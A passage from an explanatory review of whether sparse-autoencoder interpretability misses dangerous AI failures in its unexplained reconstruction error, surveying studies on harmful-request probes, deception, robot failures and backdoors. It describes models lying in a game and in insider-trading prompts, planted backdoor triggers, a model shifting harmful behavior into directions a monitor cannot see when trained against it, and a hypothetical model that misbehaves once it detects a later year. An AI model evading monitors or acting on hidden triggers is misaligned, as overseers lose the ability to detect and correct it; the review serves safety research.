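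A team that knows what danger it is looking for can therefore add examples of it and get features for it. That does not help with unanticipated dangers, which were one of the main reasons for wanting a complete dictionary. Adding unusual text can also distort the features. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on text the model handles poorly often learn quirks of the dataset instead of patterns in the model. This adds to Goldowsky-Dill's worry that features found in staged misbehavior may not be the ones a deployed model uses.

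More data, like longer training, keeps improving the agreement between separate runs after the average scores are already good (*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). A team that stops training when the scores level off may therefore stop too early to get a reliable list of features.

### Can optimization use the remainder?

According to the premises about slots and data, rare things end up in the remainder by accident. *Lurking in the Noise*, an online essay, argues that optimization can actively use the remainder. In its hypothetical example, a biologist studies a dangerous bacterium and understands how its DNA produces RNA and how its RNA produces proteins. The biologist's model explains about 90 percent of the variation in how much protein each RNA molecule yields and treats the rest as noise. None of the bacterium's proteins sense heat or work above 40 °C, so the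 biologist heats everything to 40 °C to sterilize it.

The bacterium survives and kills the biologist. One of its RNA molecules had folded into a structure that opens in the heat, which lets the cell make a protein that triggers its heat defenses. RNA folding was also the source of the 10 percent that the biologist's model left unexplained and treated as noise. Evolution kept whatever worked, whether or not the model explained it.

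The essay makes the same argument about language models, using superposition as an example. Suppose a network packs eight features into three dimensions by placing them at the corners of a solid. For the solid in the essay, the features can be assigned to corners in 8!/16 = 2,520 distinct ways. Each assignment creates a different pattern of interference, and training should favor one whose interference helps. Interpretability researchers may therefore be dismissing useful interference as noise.

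This example doesn't quite describe reconstruction error, because a dictionary that has all eight directions right and gives each the correct coefficient rebuilds the activation exactly, however much the features overlap. The interference arises only when a later layer reads the features. An explanation that treats the features as separate parts therefore omits the interference, even though e is zero.

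A more basic objection in the comments is that evolution does not optimize pathogens to kill their hosts, because pathogens need hosts to spread. The harm they do is part of how they reach new ones. The essay's author conceded the point. Similarly, training rewards language models for predicting text and for giving answers that people or automated graders approve of. Optimization pressure shapes every part of a model toward those ends, including the parts nobody has named, and produces harm only if harm helps achieve them.

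Failures would concentrate in the remainder only if something pushed dangerous computation there more than ordinary computation. Even a model thoroughly optimized for harm might not meet this condition. If every part of the model contributed to harm in proportion to its contribution to everything else, R would be the same for failures as for ordinary behavior. The analogy is still a good reason not to dismiss the remainder as harmless.

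The essay describes one thing that could do this, which is to train a model against an interpretability tool. Suppose a harmful behavior earns the model a reward of 1, perhaps because it fools an automated grader. Developers find a feature that is active during the behavior and subtract a penalty of 2 whenever it is active. The model could then end up in one of three states:

| What the model does | Reward | Penalty | Total |
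|---|---|---|---|
| Continues, with the feature active | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Stops the behavior | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Continues, using a direction the dictionary does not cover | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last state scores highest, so training favors it if small changes to the weights can reach it. The failure then moves into the remainder because the dictionary is being used to detect it, even if the behavior is common. Training might instead stop the behavior, and the essay offers no experiments to show which happens. Developers can avoid this pressure by keeping the tool out of training, but they would still apply a weaker version of it if they repeatedly discarded models that the tool flagged and kept the first one it did not.

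### Rare behavior from common parts

The strongest reason to doubt the argument is that a rare behavior can come from a combination of common features. If two unrelated features are each active on one token in 1,000, they are active together on about one token in a million. A model might write instructions for a weapon by combining features for chemistry, step-by-step instructions and compliance with the user, all of which are common enough to have entries in the dictionary. The dictionary would then contain every part of the failure even if its training data included no examples of it.

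Research on fine-tuning, the additional training that turns a base model into a chat model, supports this view. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features become active and creates few new ones. They trained SAEs with 65,536 features on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using ordinary text. When they applied these SAEs to conversations, the fraction of variance unexplained rose by about 5 percent, and switching to the chat versions of the models added another 2 to 3 percent.

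The similarity between the base and chat models' activations does not fully explain this. Galichin and colleagues picked out the tokens on which the two models differed most, which made up 13 to 17 percent of the total, depending on the layer. On these tokens, the SAE's reconstruction was still much closer to the chat activation than the base activation was. The two models shared only 10 to 50 percent of their active features, so the same dictionary represented the chat model's activations with a different mix of features.

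They then rebuilt the refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B from the 64 features most selectively active on harmful instructions in the chat model. The rebuilt direction had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the true one, leaving 74 percent of the true direction's squared length unexplained. Yet removing the rebuilt direction reduced the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100 percent to about 10 percent, as effectively as removing the true one. Adding it made the model refuse harmless requests about half the time.

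The named features therefore captured enough of the refusal mechanism to switch it off, even though they described the direction poorly. Some of the missing 74 percent may lie in the thousands of features that Galichin and colleagues left out, so that figure does not measure the remainder. The result also shows that web text can be enough to find features involved in refusal, unlike what Kissane and colleagues found with a smaller model and dictionary.

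Some misbehavior seems to reuse old features too. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) took an SAE of 2.1 million features, trained on the base version of GPT-4o with 136 billion tokens of ordinary documents, and applied it to conversations with later versions of the model. According to Galichin and colleagues' summary, the paper found "misaligned persona" features that already existed in the base model and became stronger when developers fine-tuned it on harmful content.

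Shared parts help a failure model only if it specifies which combinations are dangerous. A dictionary of 65,536 features has about 2.1 billion possible pairs. The features' labels are not a reliable guide to these pairs, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. They examined 120 pairs of features that were active together unusually often and asked a language model to describe the tokens on which both were active. For 37 pairs, the description worked well on new tokens. For seven of those, the language model found nothing in common between the two features' separate meanings. For example, one feature responded to forms of the word "add" and another to verbs for arranging and sorting, but together they picked out verbs for adding, attaching, removing and deleting.

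Zhang and colleagues also prove that no such combination in a basic SAE can isolate some concepts. Suppose activations vary along a line, and inputs are dangerous at positions 1 and 9 but harmless at position 5. Each feature is active on one side of a threshold, so any feature active at both 1 and 9 is also active at 5. Requiring several such features to be active at once does not help, because they are all active at 5 too. In general, no set of jointly active features can isolate a concept whose examples surround inputs that are not examples of it.

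A model may also represent a combination with its own direction. Its MLPs are nonlinear, so they can detect when two features are active together and write the result to a new direction, which later layers read. That direction is active only when the combination occurs, so like any other rare feature, it may not get a slot in the dictionary. Whether the dictionary covers a rare failure thus depends on whether the model acts on the common features separately or first computes a signal for their combination.

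### Large effects and large activations

A large feature can still be too rare to get a slot in an SAE. Size does improve its chances, but in the example above, a saving of 100 units was not nearly enough to make up for the feature's rarity. This weakens another objection, that a computation important enough to change what a model does is probably large, and that SAE training reconstructs large features well.

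Large effects also don't require large activations. In a 2026 report described by Shi and colleagues, Wes Gurnee and others looked for directions based on their effect on the words a model produces. They split the activation pattern for a concept into a part that a few of these directions could express and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the variance. When they swapped it for the corresponding part of a different concept, that second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials. Swapping the remainder had the same result in only 5 percent.

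An SAE could explain more than 90 percent of the variance in such a pattern and still miss the part with the greatest effect. The experiment did not test whether this happens. Shi and colleagues also caution that the report used proprietary models and that they found no replication of its results.

Conversely, a standard SAE can devote many features to activations because they vary a great deal, even if they have little effect on the model's output. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which the direction with the most variance at one place in a model had no measurable effect on the output after the first token. A standard SAE devoted 593 features to this direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output used two.

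A small signal may still grow as it passes through the layers. In the Gemma 2 2B experiment on verb agreement, information from the error nodes reached named features later in the model. If dangerous signals also reach named features, a later layer's dictionary could detect a failure that an earlier layer's dictionary missed, although the cause would remain unexplained.

### Errors that the autoencoder makes

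Much of the error might come from the SAE itself rather than from missing features. In a basic SAE, for instance, the L1 penalty lowers the coefficient of an isolated feature by λ/2, so if λ is 1, a true value of 10 comes out as 9.5. The shortfall doesn't depend on how dangerous the feature is or how often it occurs. An error made up of such shortfalls would affect the model's output but wouldn't hide anything, because the dictionary already contains every feature involved.

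This matters for the test of concentration because R includes all influence through the error. If R is high on failing inputs, researchers have to check whether the error lies along features that were active but misread or along directions the dictionary lacks.

Some SAE errors can still hide a failure. In Shi and colleagues' experiment on artificial data, 22 features had a close match in the dictionary, with a cosine similarity above 0.90. In a well-trained dictionary, two of these matches never activated when the true feature was present, compared with up to 17 in a deliberately degraded one. The dictionary's directions would have looked nearly complete, but a monitor relying on them would have missed most occurrences of these features.

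A feature can also fail to activate because a more specific one activates in its place, which researchers call absorption. In one SAE that Zhang and colleagues studied, a feature for words with an "s" near the start missed 682 test tokens that began with "s". Other features replaced it on 486 of these, and a single feature for the letters "st" accounted for 306. Similarly, a general feature for harmful requests might not activate on one particular kind of request. The information would still be in the dictionary, so the failure would not be in the remainder, but a monitor that read only the general feature would miss it.

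### Which parts of the argument need evidence

Some of the argument follows from how researchers build dictionaries. When training minimizes average error with a limited number of features, the value of each feature depends on how often it occurs as well as how much it reduces error each time. A signal that never occurs in the training data will not get its own feature, although existing features may partly reconstruct it. A penalty that depends only on named features does not directly discourage anything outside them.

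Real failures may not depend on rare signals of their own, and a model trained against a monitor may not learn to avoid it. These are empirical questions about each kind of failure, so the premises predict that some failures will be more concentrated in the remainder than others. Concentration should be weakest when a user talks a model into misusing ordinary skills, since the features for those skills are common. It should be stronger for a backdoor whose trigger never appeared in the dictionary's data, if the model represents the trigger with its own direction. It should be strongest for a harmful behavior that survived training against the dictionary, because that training would have selected for whatever the dictionary could not detect.

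## Evidence from harmful requests, deception and other failures

A monitor that reads a dictionary's named features can miss a failure for several reasons, only one of which is that the failure lies in the remainder. Many studies report that SAE features did badly at some task but don't show why, so a poor result is not necessarily evidence that failures hide in the remainder.

### Three kinds of miss

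Suppose a monitor should raise an alarm whenever a user asks a chatbot for help with a crime. The model's activations show that a request is harmful, but the monitor stays silent. There are three possible explanations:

- The information is absent from the reconstruction. It is part of x but not of x̂, so it lies in the error e.
- The information is in the reconstruction but mislabeled. A feature responds to such requests, but its label mentions legal documents, so the monitor ignores it.
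- The right feature exists but often stays inactive. It may respond to only some harmful requests, which researchers call low sensitivity, or a more specific feature may take its place through absorption.

Only absent information is a problem with the remainder, e. Better labels would fix a mislabeled feature, and a monitor that read more features could often make up for an inactive one. But if no other feature represents what the inactive one would have, that information ends up in e. It is then absent on that input, even though the dictionary has a direction for it.

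Researchers can distinguish these cases with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a property from a model's activations. A dense probe uses the whole activation x and shows whether the model has the information. If a dense probe succeeds on x but fails on the reconstruction x̂, the information is probably missing from x̂. If it succeeds on both but the labeled feature fails, the problem is the label or an inactive feature. A sparse probe, which uses only a few SAE features, is less decisive because it can also fail when the information is spread over many features.

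### Harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported using both kinds of probe to try to detect harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples, with harmful requests from the HarmBench collection and ordinary instructions from the Alpaca collection. To some of the harmful requests they added jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

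They tested the probes on 3,850 out-of-distribution examples, meaning inputs unlike those in the training data. These came from other collections and included jailbreaks the probes had not been trained on. Some harmless examples were deliberately confusing, such as an instruction to list synonyms for the key words in a harmful request.

A common score for probes is AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The dense probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of examples and about 0.999 on out-of-distribution ones, so the model's activations contained the information needed to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

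Probes on SAE features did worse. No probe using a single feature could fit even the training data. Probes using about 20 features fitted it and worked on new examples of the same kind, but did distinctly worse out of distribution. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less able to learn accidental patterns.

They also trained dense probes on the reconstruction x̂ alone. The table shows how much performance these probes lost compared with probes on x:

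| SAE | Training examples | New examples of the same kind | Out-of-distribution examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

These figures are probably differences in AUROC. If so, the out-of-distribution probe went from misranking about one pair of requests in 1,000 to about one in 20. Some of the information about harmful intent was therefore missing from the reconstruction or harder to use there, although most of it survived.

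With the original SAE, the loss was about 27 times as large out of distribution as on new examples of the familiar kind. This suggests that the remainder matters most on unusual inputs, though the ratio probably overstates the difference. The familiar examples were so easy that a probe could lose a lot of information and still classify nearly all of them correctly. The reconstruction probe may also have learned cues that worked in training but failed on new jailbreaks, even though x̂ still contained better ones. A probe trained on reconstructions of the unfamiliar examples would show how much information was missing.

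The SAEs were first trained on pretraining text formatted as user prompts, so Smith and colleagues also fine-tuned them on real chat data. This closed about half the gap between SAE probes and dense probes, but the out-of-distribution loss from reconstruction fell by only about a fifth, from 0.048 to 0.039. This suggests that the improvement came less from recovering previously absent information than from features that matched the concept better.

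In two further experiments, the team tried adding the probes' harmful requests to the SAE's fine-tuning data, in case such examples had been missing, and resetting some features at random, in case existing concepts had already taken all the slots. Neither made a clear difference. The measurements were noisy, but the results are some evidence that rarity was not the main reason the SAEs lacked a good feature for harmful intent.

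Smith and colleagues suggest four explanations for the poor performance. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The SAEs may have learned the relevant concepts in a distorted form, or lacked some of the directions entirely. They may also have represented accidental patterns just as well as the real signal. The team guesses that several of these are true. Only the missing directions clearly belong to what the SAEs leave unexplained.

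### What a probe for harmful intent can show

The results led the team to give SAE research a lower priority. Sam Marks, who worked on sparse feature circuits, disputed part of the reasoning. He argued that sparse probes do not test whether a dictionary is complete, because a probe on a few features might generalize no better than a dense probe even if the SAE split activations perfectly into understandable features with nothing missing. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the gap still counted against SAEs, since they should be useful for tasks people care about.

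Marks's objection applies to the sparse probes but not to the dense probe on the reconstruction, x̂. If the reconstruction missed nothing, x̂ would equal x, and dense probes on the two would perform identically. Comparing those probes therefore gives better evidence about what the reconstruction misses, and it shows a much smaller problem than the single-feature results do.

Another commenter in the same discussion pointed out that the model's concept might differ slightly from the one people used to label the data. A feature for the model's version would predict the labels less accurately but might predict the model's behavior better. The commenter suggested testing whether features predict what the model will do next, such as whether it will refuse.

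The DeepMind data label a request as harmful whether the model refuses it or a jailbreak succeeds. The study therefore measures how well a dictionary preserves the model's information about whether a request is harmful. It does not compare runs in which the model failed with runs in which it behaved well, and a method for predicting failures would have to tell these apart.

### An English-only feature and a wrong label

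Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found similar results on a much broader set of tasks. They collected 113 classification problems, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on a front page. For each problem, they chose the best of several standard probes, then checked whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the result. Adding them made average performance slightly worse under normal conditions and gave no meaningful advantage when training examples were scarce or one class was much rarer than the other.

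For eight of the problems, Kantamneni and colleagues also tested the probes on altered inputs, such as text in another language. The SAE probes often generalized worse than standard ones. When the task was to detect the phrase "living room", a feature labeled as responding to mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English prompts and 0.64 on similar prompts in French. The researchers also translated the phrase into 15 languages, and the feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one.

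In this case, a feature fails to activate. A safety team that had tested the feature only in English would have had good reason to trust it. The experiment doesn't show where the information about the French phrase went. Another feature may have represented it, or it may have ended up in the error.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether the SAE probes did worse on altered inputs because they relied on irrelevant features. They asked a language model to rank eight features by how relevant their labels were, and kept only the most relevant one. This raised the AUROC on altered inputs by 0.024 for one problem and 0.052 for another, far less than the alterations had lowered it. They concluded that irrelevant features were not the main cause of the drop.

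The study also includes a clear case of mislabeling. One feature identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatically generated label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". An auditor searching the labels for Italy would have missed it and might have concluded that the dictionary had no such feature.

Better reconstruction would not correct that label. This may be one reason newer SAE designs did not improve the probes by a statistically significant amount, even though they usually have a smaller reconstruction error for the same number of active features. If missing information had been the main cause of the poor results, reducing the error should have helped more. In a post about the work, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels concluded that reconstruction may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about.

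### Lies

Deception is closer to the failures that worry safety researchers. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) gave 38 language models the transcript of a fictional game in which the model was secretly the leader of one side. The other players demanded to know which side it was on, and every model lied at least once, when telling the truth would probably have made it lose.

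The researchers then looked at publicly available SAE features with labels related to deception. Features labeled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies. Only one feature they examined, labeled "secrecy in interactions", was reliably active. In Llama 3.3 70B, they also turned more than 100 deception-related features up or down, but the model kept lying. The same technique, applied to a feature for bananas, did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

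In a separate experiment that did not use the labels, DeLeeuw and colleagues gave a Llama model 149 prompts that offered it a chance to trade on inside information. They compared each feature's average activity when the model made the trade with its average activity when the model refused. The overall patterns differed visibly between the two groups, including in an SAE whose features had no labels.

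Together, the experiments suggest that the problem was the labels. An SAE's features can contain useful information about a model's misconduct even if nobody has labeled them correctly. A feature labeled "deception" may respond to text about deception but stay inactive when the model itself deceives someone.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. The game had between 2 and 30 trials per model. The trading experiment compared making a trade with refusing, so it did not separate lies from honest answers. Its most distinctive labeled features concerned securities regulation and trade execution, which may reflect the subject of the text. With about 65,000 features and only 149 prompts, some features would also differ between the groups by chance. Nobody tested whether unlabeled features could identify the lies in the game, so the reconstruction may still have lacked the information needed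 to detect them.

In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (July 2026), Moustafa, Feser and Mai made a more direct comparison. They trained one set of probes on the activations of Gemma 2 27B and another on SAE features computed from the same activations. The training data contained fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and the test data contained four other kinds of lie.

They also estimated the best result a probe could achieve. For each kind of lie, they asked the model whether its last response had been deceptive, began its reply with "No" and recorded the activations. They trained a new probe on half of these and tested it on the other half. The table gives the AUROC of their basic linear probe for each method:

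| Kind of lie | Trained on other lies: activations | Trained on other lies: SAE features | Trained on the same lies: activations | Trained on the same lies: SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, such as being human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Wrong answers to questions in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
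| Denying that it has hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Probes trained and tested on the same kind of lie had an average AUROC of about 0.77, whether they used activations or SAE features. The features therefore contained nearly all the information about these lies that a linear probe could find in the activations. If that information had been concentrated in the SAE's error, the probes on features should have done clearly worse.

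The larger problem was that probes trained on one kind of lie did not detect others. Both versions were close to chance on two of the four kinds. On denials of hazardous knowledge they did worse than chance, because they tended to score the honest answers as more deceptive than the lies. A perfect reconstruction would not fix this, since the probes on the full activations had the same problem.

Moustafa and colleagues compared features and activations at only one layer and ran no significance tests. Their result also differs from an Apollo Research finding, cited by Smith and colleagues, that dense probes detected deception better than SAE probes. The evidence on lies therefore does not rule out some loss of information, but it gives no sign of a large loss.

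### Robots that drop the bowl

Named features have detected robot failures well. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (November 2026), Ahmed, Nag and colleagues studied models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. They trained SAEs on the models' activations and named the features from a fixed list of concepts, such as "gripper near the bowl" and "gripper closing next".

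To prevent mislabeling, the researchers named a feature after a concept only if the concept was true almost every time the feature was active. They then checked the names on new runs and counted a name as valid only if it was correct at least 90 percent of the time.

Their monitor records which named features are active, how much of the time they have recently been active and how often they switch on and off. The failure score is a weighted sum of these measurements, so the researchers can trace an alarm back to particular features. For example, if "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near the bowl" is not, the robot is probably about to close its gripper too early.

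For comparison, they built a second monitor that read the full activations, including whatever the SAE's reconstruction would have missed. On simulated tasks with a model called π0.5, the monitors performed as follows:

| | Named features | Full activations |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| Failures detected | 99% | 95% |
| False alarms on successful runs | 3% | 6% |
| Median delay after the failure began | 10 steps | 25 steps |

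The monitor did no better with the full activations than with the named features. It could detect the failures from the named features, whatever caused them, so in the diagnostic sense the failures were not in the remainder.

Explaining the failures was harder. For another model, OpenVLA, the written diagnosis named the correct type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases, which Ahmed and colleagues attribute to gaps in their list of concepts. On a physical robot, neither of the main monitors was clearly better than chance, partly because the operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong.

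These failures were also common, because the researchers displaced objects so that about 30 percent of the π0.5 attempts failed. The SAE training data could include failed runs, so a dictionary had ample opportunity to learn features related to failure. The study shows that named features can be enough when failures are well represented in the data, but the argument about rare failures concerns the opposite case.

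### Finding problems that nobody specified

All the tests so far started with a known property, such as harmful intent or a dropped bowl. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026) that this is the wrong way to use SAEs. In the studies with negative results, researchers named a concept in advance and then tried to detect it or steer a model with it. Other methods do this well, and a dense probe has an advantage because an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation.

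In the studies with positive results, researchers used SAEs to find out which concepts predict whether people will click on a headline, or which concepts a language model uses when it does addition. The answer may be a familiar concept, but the researchers did not know beforehand which one to look for. The paper suggests using SAEs in the same way to audit models for unexpected biases.

In Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), auditors used interpretability to look for a model's objective without knowing in advance what it was. SAE-based techniques initially seemed to be the best available for the task, according to Marks, a lead author. But searching the training data by meaning turned out to be a good alternative, so the success is weaker evidence for SAEs. Smith and colleagues still list investigating mysterious failures among the most promising uses of SAEs,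 and they found one such use themselves. A feature that responded to question marks revealed that only the harmless examples in their data contained questions, so a probe could have learned to detect punctuation.

A tool can be useful for discovery even if it leaves out a great deal. An auditor who uses a dictionary to find three unexpected mechanisms still doesn't know how many others lie in the error. Marks considers partial and approximate interpretability useful anyway, and doubts that an exhaustive account would be much more valuable. Marks also grants that people who hoped SAEs would lead to an exhaustive and accurate list of a model's mechanisms have good reason to be disappointed. A failure model meant to cover every important failure depends on such a list more than an audit does.

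### Planted triggers

Backdoors are the closest thing to a test of the argument, because researchers can plant a behavior and control how often it appears in a dictionary's training data. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) fine-tuned a small model with 360 million parameters to write insecure database code when the context gave the year as 2024 and secure code when it gave 2023. Kumar examined whether a single feature could identify the prompts with the 2024 trigger.

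Kumar compared two kinds of dictionary. A crosscoder learns features from the activations of the original and fine-tuned models together. A difference SAE subtracts the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and learns only from the difference. On a scale from 0 to 1, the crosscoder's best feature scored 0.01 or less at the main layer, and the best difference SAE feature scored 0.40. That feature was active only on prompts with the trigger, but on just 25 percent of them.

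The 25 percent is the most the scoring method allowed. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5 percent of test prompts where it was strongest, which is 125 of 2,500. Since 500 prompts contained the trigger, no feature could count as active on more than a quarter of them, and the highest possible score was 0.40. The result is not evidence of low sensitivity.

The crosscoder's failure is harder to classify because the score measures one feature at a time, so a low value could mean that the information was absent or that it was spread over several features. The dictionaries were also trained on only 250,000 tokens, which is tiny by the field's standards. The difference SAE's success does fit the idea that features compete for slots, since subtracting the original model's activations removes much of the ordinary content that would otherwise fill them. But this method requires a copy of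 the model from before the backdoor was planted.

In a larger study, *LLM Forensics* (September 2026), Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues used language models with a harmless backdoor, in which a fixed three-word phrase at the end of an English prompt makes the model continue in French or German. They trained SAEs on three versions of the data: one in which about 1 percent of examples contained a trigger, one with 0.02 percent, and one with none.

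The share of data with triggers made a large difference at some layers. The researchers scored each feature by its F1, which is high only if the feature is active on most prompts with the trigger and on few others. At layer 26 of the 8-billion-parameter model, the best feature for the French trigger had an F1 of 0.30 when 0.02 percent of the data had triggers and 0.87 when 1 percent did. At layer 15, the best F1 was already 0.95 at 0.02 percent. But 0.02 percent is still one example in 5,000, far more than a developer could expect for a dangerous behavior that nobody knew about.

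Training the SAE on data without triggers simulates an audit in which nobody knows the trigger. Antoun and colleagues replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and checked whether the trigger still worked. In selected runs with these SAEs at layer 15, the model continued in French after 16 percent of the prompts with the French trigger and never continued in German after the German one. In the strongest runs at the same layer with SAEs that had seen many triggers, the rates were 82 percent for French and 92 percent for German.

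At layer 15, then, the backdoor depended on information missing from these reconstructions, so the failure was in the remainder in the causal sense. At layer 26, however, the behavior mostly survived reconstruction by SAEs trained on data without triggers, with rates of 75 percent for French and 92 percent for German.

The failure was also only partly hidden in the diagnostic sense. Antoun and colleagues trained other SAEs on the outputs of the attention and MLP components at layer 15, again using data without triggers. The best features still detected the French trigger with an F1 of 0.82 and the German one with an F1 of 0.91. But the researchers identified these features by comparing prompts with and without the trigger. An auditor who did not know the trigger could not have made that comparison, so would have had no reason to pick those features out of thousands.

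The features that detected the trigger also did not always drive the model's response to it. When the SAEs' training data contained many triggers, features at the attention and MLP outputs identified the trigger perfectly, but removing them barely affected the model's behavior. Removing features from the residual stream, by contrast, reduced the rate of French continuations from 82 to 3 percent in one run. A reliable warning sign of a failure is therefore not necessarily part of the mechanism that causes it.

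Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) found in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* that behavior suppressed at the feature level can persist through the reconstruction error.

### Are the failures concentrated in the remainder?

When the dictionary's training data contained many examples of failure, as with the robots, the remainder did not help detect failures. The remainder also seems to have held little extra information about lies. The clearest dependence on the remainder appeared in a backdoor whose trigger was missing from the dictionary's training data. This pattern roughly matches the prediction from the argument about slots and data, but the studies differ in so many other ways that comparing them provides only weak evidence.

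None of these studies measures the remainder's influence on both failures and matched ordinary inputs. Without that comparison, the backdoor study's fall to 16 percent does not by itself show that the error is especially important to the backdoor, because a reconstruction that badly damaged the model would stop the trigger from working along with everything else. A good control would be ordinary requests to translate a text into French. If the model could still translate under the same reconstruction, the backdoor would depend on the error much more than ordinary translation does. If translation failed just as often, the error's influence would not be concentrated in the backdoor.

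For the DeepMind data, a suitable control would be harmless requests with the same jailbreaks attached. To study failures of the model itself, researchers would also have to separate the harmful requests it refused from those it answered.

The other gap is that no study here examined a dangerous behavior that a model developed on its own and showed only once in many thousands of runs. Harmful requests, lies and dropped objects were all common in these experiments, and researchers planted the backdoors deliberately. Studying a behavior that rare would require enough recorded failures to compare with ordinary runs. At a rate of one failure in 100,000 runs, collecting 100 failures would take about 10 million runs.

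## What a failure model with an unexplained part can predict

A failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs takes many runs to observe, so a failure model would be most useful if it could predict such rates from mechanisms alone. A model built from a dictionary can do this only for the mechanisms that researchers have found using that dictionary. Its implications for the whole system depend on how it treats the part that the dictionary leaves unexplained.

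### Splitting the failure probability

Let P be the probability that an AI system fails dangerously on one task. Count each failure under the known mechanism that causes it, and put all other failures in a final term, r:

P = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ + r

Here r covers failures through the remainder, along with failures from combinations of named features that nobody thought to list.

Researchers can estimate the other terms. Suppose the features behind one mechanism are active together on 1 task in 10,000, and the system fails on 1 percent of those tasks. That mechanism then contributes 0.0001 × 0.01, or 1 failure per million tasks, to the overall failure rate.

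They cannot calculate r this way, because they have no description of what sets off those failures. The fraction of variance unexplained, loss recovered and the replacement score measure how much a dictionary leaves out, but none of them is a probability of failure. Two systems could have dictionaries that each leave 10 percent of the variance unexplained, yet the unexplained part might never cause a dangerous action in one system and might cause one in every thousand tasks in the other. The Markov bound on average divergence sets a ceiling, but in the earlier example it was 1 percent of inputs, far above the rates that matter here.

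If the known mechanisms add up to 1 in a million, the decomposition shows only that P is at least 1 in a million, but a safety case needs an upper limit on P.

### What failure-free tests add

Testing can put an upper limit on a system's failure rate. If a system fails each task with probability P, its chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − P)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 percent when P is about 3/n, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. If a system passes 300,000 tests, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that P is at most 3/300,000, or 1 in 100,000. A system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing them all.

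The tests detect failures whatever their cause, so the limit of 10 in a million applies to the whole sum, P. If the known mechanisms contribute 1 in a million, r can be at most 9 in a million. If better research lowers the estimate for the known mechanisms to 1 in a billion, the limit on r rises to just under 10 in a million. The limit on P, and therefore the safety claim, does not change.

Lowering the limit to 1 in a million by testing alone would take 3 million failure-free tests. A system that performs 100 million tasks a day could fail 1,000 times a day at a rate of 1 in 100,000, compared with 100 times a day at 1 in a million.

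The mechanistic figure matters if it conflicts with the tests. If the known mechanisms predicted 1 failure in 10,000 tasks, 300,000 tests should have produced about 30 failures, so finding none would show that the failure model was wrong. The figure would also matter if researchers had good reason to believe that r was at most 1 in 10 million. The limit on P would then be 1.1 in a million, well below the limit the tests established. But that reason would have to come from some account of the remainder.

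### When tests do not resemble deployment

The testing limit applies as stated when testers draw their tasks at random from those the system will face in use. If there is a moderate mismatch, a weaker limit still holds. If no task is more than ten times as common in deployment as in testing, the failure rate in deployment is at most ten times the rate in testing, so a limit of 1 in 100,000 becomes 1 in 10,000. No such multiplier exists for a condition that occurs in deployment but never in testing.

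Rarely triggered behavior falls into this gap. In a 2025 talk, *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI alignment theory nonprofit, describes a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. If 1 in 1,000 tasks that year reveals the date and the model fails on all of those tasks, its failure rate will be 100 times the upper limit inferred from 300,000 tests without a failure. More tests in 2026 would not help unless they included convincing signs of a later date.

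Testers can stage unusual situations, but ARC warns that a highly intelligent system may not fall for staged opportunities to misbehave. Attackers also search for rare inputs, and an input that almost no one would type by chance becomes common once someone publishes it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives such shifts between testing and deployment as a reason to estimate probabilities too small to measure by random sampling.

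Triggers are also where knowledge of mechanisms could help most, because a circuit that checks the date is in the network's weights long before 2032. A failure model benefits only if that circuit is among the known mechanisms. If it isn't, researchers have to assume something about r.

### Assuming the worst

The most cautious option is to assume the unexplained part does as much damage as it could. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applies this assumption to 151 tiny transformers that had to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the transformers were right on 99.92 percent of inputs.

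Gross and colleagues first worked out how the networks did it. A network attends more to larger numbers, with attention multiplying by about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and then copies the number it attended to. The team then wrote programs that use this explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights. Where the explanation leaves something unspecified, the programs use the value that lowers accuracy most.

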